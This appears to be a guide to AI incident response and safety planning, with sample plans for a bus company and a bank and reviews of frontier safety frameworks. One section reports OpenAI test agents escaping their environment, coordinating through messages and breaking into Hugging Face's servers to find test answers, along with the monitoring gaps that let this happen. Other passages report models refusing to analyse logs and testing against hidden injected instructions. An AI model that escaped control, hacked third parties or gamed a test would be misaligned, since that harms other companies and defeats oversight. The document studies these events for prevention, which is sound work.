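With ordinary software, an engineer can usually repeat the steps that caused a fault, find the faulty line and correct it. An AI model may give the wrong answer to the same input only occasionally. If it fails in 2 percent of attempts, someone who tries that input 20 times has a two in three chance of never seeing the failure. By the rule of three, it takes about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Confirming a fix takes about 150 attempts without a failure.

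The company also can't fix the model by correcting a line of code about airport coaches, because no such line exists. It could instead add an instruction, put the coach's rules in the data the tool reads, or have separate software send every email about the airport to a clerk. Adding an instruction is the easiest fix but the least reliable, since the model may ignore it or start refusing passes on other routes as well. Whichever fix it chooses, the company should rerun its 200 test emails before turning the tool back on.

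The supplier controls the model, and may rent it from another company. The contract should therefore give the bus company a contact it can reach within hours, a record of which model version wrote each draft, and access to the previous version for some weeks after a change. The bus company should be able to turn the system off without the supplier's help.

### Telling the people affected

A search of sent mail since Tuesday finds 64 replies that mention the airport, 23 of them wrong. It won't find explanations that clerks pasted into text messages, so the company also puts a notice on its website. The email to the 23 customers can be short:

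> On Wednesday we told you that your season pass is valid on the airport coach. That was wrong, and we are sorry. You can still use your pass on the coach until Sunday. If you have already paid a fare or a penalty because of our email, reply to this message and we will refund it.

The company can send this on Thursday evening, before it knows why the tool made the mistake. Customers need to know what is true and what to do sooner than they need to know the cause.

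### Reports to authorities

The airport coach incident doesn't require a report to any authority. If the tool had sent one customer's address to another, European data protection law would require a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems in the EU must also immediately tell the supplier about a serious incident.

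Frontier developers have additional deadlines in three states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets those in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's 72-hour limit, and PolicyRisk explains when it starts. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) covers Illinois.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
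|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Determining, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
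| All three states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable law enforcement or public safety authority |
| EU Code of Practice | Learning of the model's involvement in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
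| EU Code of Practice | The same, for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

MeriTalk reports that the Illinois law as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, like New York's, but Davis Wright Tremaine appears to say that the Illinois reporting duty starts in 2028. A developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The reporting duties in California and Illinois apply to every frontier developer, including those whose revenue is too low for the state to require a framework from them.

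A developer can meet the short deadlines only if it reports before the full investigation is finished. A report in California only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later. The European code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

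### Reviewing the incident

The review should cover why the bus company learned of Tuesday's mistake on Thursday. The answers might be that the supplier gave no notice, that no test email mentioned the airport and that nobody samples timetable replies until Friday. Each answer suggests a change, which needs an owner and a date. NIST advises organisations to pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to finish. The office manager can add an airport email to the tests on Friday morning, before anyone writes the review.

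### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the company's separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan covers more than the events the law requires OpenAI to report, and its definitions are meant to help staff make decisions during an incident. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident and establish its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then makes longer-term fixes and holds a retrospective "if needed". It also checks whether it has to notify any authority.

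These are sensible steps, but the summary gives no severity levels, time limits or role names, so an outsider can't use it to judge a particular response. OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and that summer its own agents caused an incident that belonged under both plans.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. The test measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

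OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' messages, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

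A narrow fix is dangerous when nobody yet understands the problem. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The people leading that response didn't know about the agents' messages, and by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet.

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July and eventually ran code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts. It removed the agents, replaced the affected passwords and keys, and told law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, notified Hugging Face, and disclosed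 its part on 21 July.

OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026). It paused some of its training and notified other services whose accounts the agents had used. It also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, which examined the models' behaviour.

The 19 July timetable in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains the most useful detail for anyone writing a plan. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained access to 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

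OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the rule might not have been enough on 19 July, because staff only later connected the alert to the hacking tests, and they couldn't have paused the right activity before identifying it. OpenAI is therefore also building tools to find and stop tests quickly.

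Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It finished the work with an open-weight model on its own computers. An ordinary company should also check in advance that its investigators' tools will work. If one supplier provides both the bus company's email tool and the tool for searching its sent mail, switching off the account could disable both.

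### Why California did not require a report

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute's definition suggests why. A critical safety incident has to be one of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
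- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

No published account describes deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so deception is the remaining ground for reporting the incident. The agents defeated controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. A regulator would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of California legislator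 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the incident was reportable.

Bauer-Kahan has proposed lowering the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have covered the break-in, but her bill would also make companies disclose losses of control like it. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, but apparently not the agents' access to OpenAI's own secrets.

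An organisation's own definition of an incident should be wider than the law's. A legal threshold determines when an organisation must tell the government about a problem, but the organisation itself needs to know much sooner. In late May the agents had hurt nobody, and stopping them then would have interrupted only a few of OpenAI's tests. Although the agents' actions stayed below the legal threshold, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that California's did too.

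A plan needs specific triggers as well as a broad definition. OpenAI's plan already had a broad definition, but the company concluded that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its safety or security categories. It is now adding triggers that include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. Someone on call can recognise these without first deciding whether they amount to a "safety incident". The new rules will also specify which teams must respond and who may stop or restart the work.

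### Rehearsing the plan

The bus company could rehearse its plan twice a year, taking about half a day each time. Someone who didn't write the plan prepares a scenario and reveals it in stages, starting with a vague report from a driver. In the scenario, the incident lead is on a plane and one early piece of information is wrong. Staff should do as much as possible for real. They switch the tool off, ring the supplier's emergency number and search the sent mail, but the notice to customers goes only to the person running the rehearsal.

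That person should measure what people do, because a discussion in which everyone agrees on the right answer proves little. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the driver's report to reaching someone who can switch the tool off | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Time from then until the tool is off | 5 minutes | 26 minutes, because the controller's login works only in the office |
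| Affected messages found, out of 40 chosen beforehand | 40 | 31, with all the text messages missing |
| Time to write a correct notice | 2 hours | 3 hours, because nobody knew who could promise refunds |
| Refund emails answered by hand the next morning | 30 | 22 |

The company should fix the login and the search for text messages first, then repeat those two parts within a month. If every result meets its target, the next story should be harder.

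At least one rehearsal should include a decision like the one OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June, in which the alert is ambiguous and everyone would prefer to continue an expensive activity. The person running the rehearsal should record whether the participants stop, how long they take and what evidence they ask for. At the bus company, the alert could be a single odd email at four o'clock on a Friday, with 300 drafts waiting.

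## A sample plan for a bank's loan assistant

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan may never find out, because the applicant goes to another lender without knowing that the bank missed something in the file. By contrast, when the bus company's email tool promises a refund by mistake, the customer soon writes to ask for the money. The bank therefore needs a careful plan for an AI tool that summarises loan applications, even if a human officer makes every decision.

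Zunger works through an AI tool for loan officers in a video accompanying his post, and *Building Safer Technology* uses AI-assisted bank loans for both its first worked example and its sample plan. The plan below uses the same example but is for an imaginary American bank with 2,000 loan applications a month. All its figures, including the test results, are illustrative. A real bank would have to measure its own, and would get little help from its regulators' revised guidance on model risk, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI.

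### The plan

**Loan summary assistant: safety plan, version 1, 11 January 2027**

**Purpose.** Officers spend about 30 minutes reading each application. The assistant reads the application and its supporting documents and writes a one-page summary, which should cut the officer's reading time to 15 minutes. An officer makes the loan decision.

**Limits.** The assistant does not score applicants, recommend decisions or write to anyone. It can read the file for one application at a time and cannot change it. For loans above $50,000, a senior officer also reads the whole file. Officers take their reasons for a refusal from the documents, never from the summary.

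**Risk we accept.** A serious omission is one that could change the decision, the amount or the interest rate. We accept serious omissions in up to ten summaries a month (0.5 percent), provided we correct every affected decision we find. We do not accept a refusal by an officer who has not opened the applicant's income documents.

| Failure | Harm | Mitigation | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
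| The summary omits an important fact, such as a second income or a debt | A wrong refusal, or a loan the applicant can't repay | A list of facts that every summary must cover; officers check income and debts in the documents | Head of lending | Up to ten serious omissions a month, some of which officers miss |
| The assistant takes average job length for average continuous employment | Refusals for contractors who are never out of work | Ordinary software calculates the figure from job dates, and the summary shows the dates | Data manager | Applicants give wrong dates or none |
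| It invents a fact | A loan based on savings that don't exist | Every figure links to its source, and software blocks figures without one | Product manager | A real figure with the wrong label |
| It confuses an earlier loan with the new one | Wrong debts or conditions | The file keeps old and new loans in separate sections | Data manager | Old terms in a scanned letter |
| It emphasises different facts for different groups | Unfair refusals | A fixed order of facts; quarterly comparison of similar applicants | Compliance officer | Differences too small to detect |
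| It obeys instructions hidden in an applicant's document | A loan obtained by fraud | Software removes hidden text; the assistant has no power to act | Security manager | Misleading text in plain view |
| Officers trust the summary without checking | Other failures go unnoticed | One-click links to documents; a log of which ones officers open | Head of lending | Officers open a document but don't read it |

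**Roles.** The head of lending owns this plan. The compliance officer reviews it and puts objections in writing. The chief risk officer approves the release. Any loan officer may switch the assistant off, but only the chief risk officer may allow it back on. The operations manager leads the response to incidents. Each of them has a deputy, but the head of lending may not deputise for the chief risk officer.

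| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 past applications, checked against the original documents | No serious omissions | 0 |
| The same 600 applications | No invention that could change a decision | 0 |
| 60 applicants with contract, seasonal or interrupted work | All 60 employment figures correct | 60 (first run: 41) |
| 40 files that mention an earlier loan | No confusion between the loans | 0 |
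| 50 documents with hidden instructions, five runs each | No summary follows them | 0 |
| 100 pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name or age | Blind readers find one summary more favourable in at most 5 pairs | 3 |
| 40 summaries with planted omissions, read by officers | Officers catch at least 30 | 31 (first run: 17) |

**Release conditions.** The assistant stays off until the version we will use has passed every test, the compliance officer has written answers to any objections, and the head of lending has shown that loan officers could work without it for two weeks.

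**Monitoring.** In the first month after a release or a change of model, senior officers recheck 600 random applications, including refusals. After that, they recheck 100 random applications a month, plus 50 that look risky, such as refusals decided in under five minutes. The bank switches the assistant off if the officers find two serious omissions in a random sample of 100, or six in a random sample of 600.

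**Incident page.** If a summary contains an error that could affect a decision:

1. Switch the assistant off and ring the operations manager, at any hour.
2. Read whole files by hand, starting with the oldest applications.
3. Save the summaries, the documents and the model version before changing anything.
4. Find every application the same fault could have affected. A different officer reconsiders each refusal and writes to the applicant.
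5. The compliance officer decides the same day whether to tell a regulator.
6. Rerun the tests before asking the chief risk officer to allow the assistant back on.

**Next review.** 12 July 2027, or earlier after an incident or any change of model, data or use.

### Why omissions come first

Summaries probably leave out important facts more often than they invent them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions. Loan files are different, but condensing a long one for a busy professional is a similar task. Omissions are also harder to notice. A loan officer who doubts a salary figure can check it against the payslips, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look for a missing debt.

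The plan defines "serious" because people and AI models can disagree widely about which facts matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, two advanced models graded the importance of the same details and agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.66.

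The list of required facts also lets the bank split the task, so the assistant handles income, debts and employment separately. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* reports that accuracy rises a lot when people split an AI task into smaller pieces.

The row about earlier loans comes from a real case. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested an AI checker at Erste Bank in Austria on 11 corporate loan applications with 13 known exceptions to the bank's lending policy. The checker correctly flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions and found others that staff had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. It missed one exception because the file ended with the conditions of a previous loan, and the model couldn't identify which loan they applied to. A person might have had trouble with that file too, so the plan changes the file rather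 than just telling the assistant to be careful.

### Tracing the employment figure

Suppose a consultant has had ten six-month contracts in the past five years, with no gaps. She has been employed continuously for 60 months, but her average job has lasted six. The bank's database stores the six-month average in a field called "average employment", but whoever wrote the assistant's instructions thought the field held the length of continuous employment.

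The assistant therefore reports that she is continuously employed for six months at a time. The officer normally wants two years, so he refuses the loan and gives length of employment as the reason. She cannot know that the bank used the wrong number.

A better model would not help, because the assistant copied the figure correctly. The 600 test applications might not reveal the error either. If the testers had compared the summaries with the database, every figure would have matched, so the plan requires them to use the original documents. If only 3 percent of applicants work on short contracts, the 600 files would include only about 18 of them, so the bank added a separate test of 60 people with unusual work histories. In the first run, 19 of their figures were wrong.

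The data manager fixed the problem at its source by having ordinary software calculate continuous employment from the start and end dates of each job. The field's name now describes what it measures. The summary shows the dates beside the result, so an officer can see ten contracts in a row. If a date is missing, it shows the result as unknown. Some applicants will still enter the wrong dates, so the compliance officer compares refusal rates for contractors and permanent employees every quarter.

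### How far to rely on the officer

The bank's officers are a weaker safeguard than the phrase "a human makes the decision" suggests. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. If loan officers caught only a third of ten serious omissions a month, about seven would reach a decision.

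Small inconveniences can make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In the bank's first practice queue, officers had to open the documents in another program, and they caught 17 of the 40 planted omissions. Once each line of the summary linked to its source, they caught 31. The officers knew it was a practice queue, so the bank should expect them to catch fewer in their normal work.

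The law also gives officers a reason to open the documents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed in the applicant's record. An officer who had read only the summary might struggle to show this. The same rule gives the bank 30 days to answer a complete application, so officers start with the oldest ones when the assistant is off.

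The bank kept the row about unfair emphasis after the Bureau changed its rules in 2026. The Bureau no longer reads the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering unintentional differences in how a practice affects different groups (KPMG, 2026). But the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unchanged, and the bank presumably doesn't want to refuse good customers.

### What 600 clean tests allow

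If 600 tests turn up no serious omissions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.5 percent. With 2,000 applications a month, the assistant could pass its main test and still make ten serious omissions every month, or 120 a year. The plan sets its risk tolerance at ten a month because 600 tests can't show that the number is any lower. If the bank's directors find ten unacceptable, they have to pay for more tests or keep officers reading whole files.

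Requiring zero failures can also reject a good tool. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2 percent would make about four serious omissions a month, well within the tolerance, but would have only a 30 percent chance of getting through 600 tests without one. The bank could instead run 1,260 tests and allow two failures, which gives the same upper limit and raises that assistant's chance of passing to 54 percent. But each file takes half an hour to check, so the extra 660 would take 330 staff hours. The bank chose the smaller test and accepted that it might reject a good tool. It can't then keep drawing new sets of 600 until one has no failures, because even a poor tool would eventually pass by chance.

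### How many live applications to recheck

If 0.5 percent of summaries contain a serious omission, the chance that a random sample of *n* applications includes at least one is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 100 applications, 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.61, so the chance of finding at least one serious omission is 39 percent. In most months the senior officers would find nothing, even though the assistant was making ten serious omissions a month. The table assumes that each recheck takes half an hour and catches every omission. The last column compares the time spent rechecking with the 500 hours a month that the assistant saves, at 15 minutes per application.

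| Applications rechecked each month | Chance of finding at least one serious omission | Average number found | Staff hours | Share of the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 0.5 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 63% | 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 600 | 95% | 3 | 300 | 60% |

Rechecking 600 every month would use up most of the benefit of having the assistant, and would still leave seven of the ten omissions undiscovered. The bank does it only in the first month after a release or a new model, when it knows least about how the assistant behaves. After that, smaller samples would take six months to reach the same 95 percent, and the assistant could make 60 serious omissions in that time. The size of the smaller sample is the plan's most debatable choice, and a bank with more vulnerable customers might reasonably choose 200.

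The mortgage industry does roughly the same. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders that sell home loans to Fannie Mae to review a random 10 percent of them each month, or a statistically valid sample. Lenders must also review loans that seem riskier, in addition to the random sample, which they use to calculate their defect rate. The requirement covers only loans that went ahead, so a bank that copied it exactly would never recheck a refusal.

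The senior officers can miss omissions too. If they noticed only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 600 summaries would fall from 95 to 78 percent. They should therefore list the important facts from the documents before they open the summary.

A second AI model could help choose the 50 risky applications, but the bank can't simply ask it whether anything is missing. In Fox and colleagues' tests, AI checkers given a flawed medical note and the correct version usually scored the flawed one lower if it contained an added or altered fact. When the flaw was an omission, most did little better than chance. Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of good ones.

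If those rates held for loans, the checker would flag about 56 summaries a month, of which two or three would have serious omissions. Reading the flagged summaries would take 28 hours a month, whereas reading the random sample of 100 takes 50 hours and turns up one omission every two months. The bank still needs the random sample to estimate how many omissions the checker misses.

The thresholds for switching the assistant off are also a compromise. If the true rate of serious omissions is exactly the accepted 0.5 percent, a random sample of 100 will contain two or more about one month in eleven, and the bank will stop an assistant that is within its tolerance. If the rate has risen to 2 percent, or 40 a month, the bank will detect the increase in the first month about 60 percent of the time. A threshold of one omission would be too sensitive, because it would stop the assistant in 39 percent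 of months at the accepted rate.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier announces in April that a new model will replace the current one in June. The bank's 600 clean results came from the old model, so the bank has none for the new one. The new model may well omit less, but the bank has no evidence of that for its own files.

The bank first runs the new model on the 600 test applications. The testers have already listed the important facts in each file, so checking a new summary takes ten minutes instead of thirty, and checking all 600 takes 100 hours. For two weeks, the new model also summarises current applications while officers continue to use the old one. The officers then repeat the practice queue, because they may check less carefully if the new summaries are better written. If everything passes, the chief risk officer approves the change and the senior officers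 recheck 600 live applications in the first month.

These two rounds of checking take 400 hours, or four-fifths of the time the assistant saves in a month. If the supplier changed its model every month, the assistant would hardly be worth having. The bank should therefore negotiate the right to stay on one version for at least six months and to receive two months' notice of any change.

If the bank uses an AI checker, it has to reset the checker's alarm threshold. Fox and colleagues found that none of the alarm thresholds from their benchmark carried over to notes from real commercial products. The employment calculation and the limits on what the assistant can open are in ordinary software, so they stay the same, but the bank still reruns their tests.

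### The half-page version

The same bank uses another AI tool to summarise the lending team's Monday meeting for people who missed it. A mistake wastes a few minutes, and the chair can spot it without a random sample or any arithmetic. But someone might mention a customer, so the tool needs more than a line in the inventory. Its plan covers the first four of Microsoft's seven points and adds an owner, a test and a review date:

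> **Meeting notes tool, 11 January 2027.** People who miss the Monday meeting spend half an hour catching up. The tool turns the recording into half a page of notes, which the chair reads and sends to the team. We do not use it for meetings about customers or about anyone's performance. The notes may leave out a decision or give a task to the wrong person, so the chair checks both before sending them. Someone may mention a customer, in which case the chair deletes that part of the recording before the tool reads it. Someone may treat the notes as lending policy, so every copy links to the policy. To test the tool, the chair compared its notes on four meetings with her own. They left out two minor points and got every task right. The office manager owns this plan and approves the tool. Anyone at the meeting may stop the recording. If the notes are wrong, the chair sends a correction the same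 day. We will review this plan on 10 January 2028, or before anyone uses the tool for another kind of meeting. This short plan applies only while the chair reads every set of notes before sending it.

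## Judging the text of a plan

The bank's loan plan is careful, but a good reviewer would still find gaps in it. Zunger has reviewers ask whether a plan covers what could go wrong, including surprises, and whether each response makes sense. A third question is whether an outsider could tell, a year later, if anyone had followed the plan.

### Reviewing the bank's plan

To judge coverage, the reviewer first reads only the description of the system and lists the ways it could fail, before looking at the team's table. Someone who starts with the table will tend to check only the rows that are there. For the loan assistant, a reviewer would probably write down that applicants' bank statements could leak or that the supplier might keep them, and the bank's plan has no row for either.

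The table can't list failures that nobody foresaw, so the reviewer invents one that isn't in it and works out how far the damage would spread. Suppose the assistant starts mixing up the two people on joint applications. The plan handles this fairly well because the monthly random sample could reveal the problem, any officer can switch the assistant off, and the incident page includes an instruction to find every application the fault could have affected.

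For the worst failures on the list, the reviewer asks what has to happen for the mitigation to work, and what else it changes. The bank's software blocks any figure that has no link to its source. This keeps invented savings out of the summary, but it also removes a real debt if the assistant fails to link it. The bank could fix this by printing "figure removed, check the documents" in place of each blocked figure.

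Finally, the reviewer names the records they would ask to see in a year's time to check each promise. The rule for switching the assistant off passes this test, because the reviewer could use the monthly recheck results and a log of when the assistant was running to check whether the bank followed it. The quarterly comparison of similar applicants fails because, although an outsider could confirm that the compliance officer made it, the plan doesn't specify how large a difference would oblige the bank to act.

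A reviewer with an hour to spare could use this checklist:

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the plan cover the failures you would expect? | Write your own list before you read the team's |
| Would it limit the damage from a failure nobody listed? | Invent one and follow it to the off switch and the incident page |
| Would each mitigation work without causing a new failure? | Trace the three worst failures step by step |
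| Does the evidence support the stated risk tolerance? | Redo the arithmetic |
| Can the people named in the plan do what it requires? | Ask two of them how long it takes and when they last did it |
| Could an outsider check each promise? | Name the record you would ask for |
| Who may depart from the plan? | Look for a name, and a place to record the reason |

### How twelve frontier frameworks scored

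Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frontier frameworks in far more detail for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored the 2025 versions against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

A framework can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It gets 0 if the company doesn't mention the subject, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if the text is exemplary. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked that it was consistent across companies. The researchers published their reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can argue about a particular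 sentence.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
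| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best of every company combined** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows the score for an imaginary company that copies the best text on each criterion from the other companies. It scores 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by using what others have already written.

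The gap is widest in governance, where the combined score is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Other industries already use risk committees, risk officers and auditors, and AI companies could adopt them now. In analysing and evaluating risks, even the combined score is only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

Several subjects were almost entirely missing:

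- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored 0 on looking for kinds of risk they had not already named, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's trial framework of 2023 had included a workstream for finding new categories, but its 2025 version did not.
- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25 percent, and none gave the probability of severe harm that it would accept.
- **Standards for safeguards.** No company scored above 10 percent on setting a number for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest share of jailbreaks that may succeed.
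- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures to show that a dangerously capable model won't cause harm was 6 percent.
- **Risk officers.** Eight companies scored 0 on having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and nobody else scored above 25.
- **Internal audit.** Seven companies scored 0, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft had the highest score, 50 percent.
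- **Independent findings.** All twelve scored 0 on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

### What these scores measure

The scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. A company with good habits will score badly if its document is thin, and good promises will earn a high score even if the company ignores them. A company may also find it easy to make ambitious promises if its models are not yet dangerous enough to test them. This could be one reason companies outside the five leading developers had the best text on 16 of the 65 criteria.

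Even as a judgement of the text, a high score shows only that the plan addresses a subject. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it before doing harm. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means a reviewer still has to judge whether each response makes sense.

The benchmark is debatable too. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, so a young industry unsurprisingly scores poorly against them. The borrowed practices also might not work. Banks had risk officers and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and nobody has shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm.

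Small differences in rank mean little. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI would disappear if the score for identifying risks counted double. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study is most useful for its individual findings, such as the lack of internal auditors, which anyone can check against the text.

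### A rubric and an index

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a different approach. They would grade a framework from A to F on seven criteria:

| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would it keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders verify both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

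The 21 indicators under these criteria include whether evidence supports the chosen safeguards, and whether the people who carry out the framework are protected from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. A short plan with a convincing argument could score well on these indicators but badly under SaferAI's method, where companies score higher for covering more subjects.

The drawback is that graders have to rely much more on their own judgement. Alaga and colleagues, who graded only imaginary frameworks as an illustration, expect inconsistent grades and admit that people may struggle to distinguish six levels of quality. They suggest surveying experts (more than 20 if possible), running a Delphi study in which experts revise their grades after a discussion, or commissioning an audit. Only the auditors would see confidential information, so they could best judge whether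 a company will keep its promises.

An ordinary organisation can use a small version of the Delphi method. At a hospital group, two people could grade a plan separately on the seven criteria, compare their reasons and then grade it again. If one grades feasibility B and the other grades it E, the second grader may know that the radiologist named in the plan is about to retire.

The most recent published grades for the frontier frameworks are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. In the safety frameworks domain, the panel used SaferAI's four dimensions but chose its own weights. The table compares the results with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

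| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Anthropic's grade rose after it rewrote its policy, even though one expert thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the group. xAI's grade fell although it had not changed its framework since August 2025, which suggests a one-step difference in grade may come from the graders rather than the text. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D- without publishing a framework, partly because they had signed a general set of commitments.

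The panel also found that the revised plans still rarely set numerical thresholds and often don't make clear who can stop a release. xAI does have numerical thresholds for some risks, but its framework doesn't connect them to particular safeguards, so exceeding one has no definite consequence.

The index's overall grades are a poor guide to the frameworks alone, because they also depend on matters such as military contracts and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The framework grades are already dated. The panel read version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its grading sheets for OpenAI list the Preparedness Framework of 2025 but not the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July, according to the Future of Life Institute.

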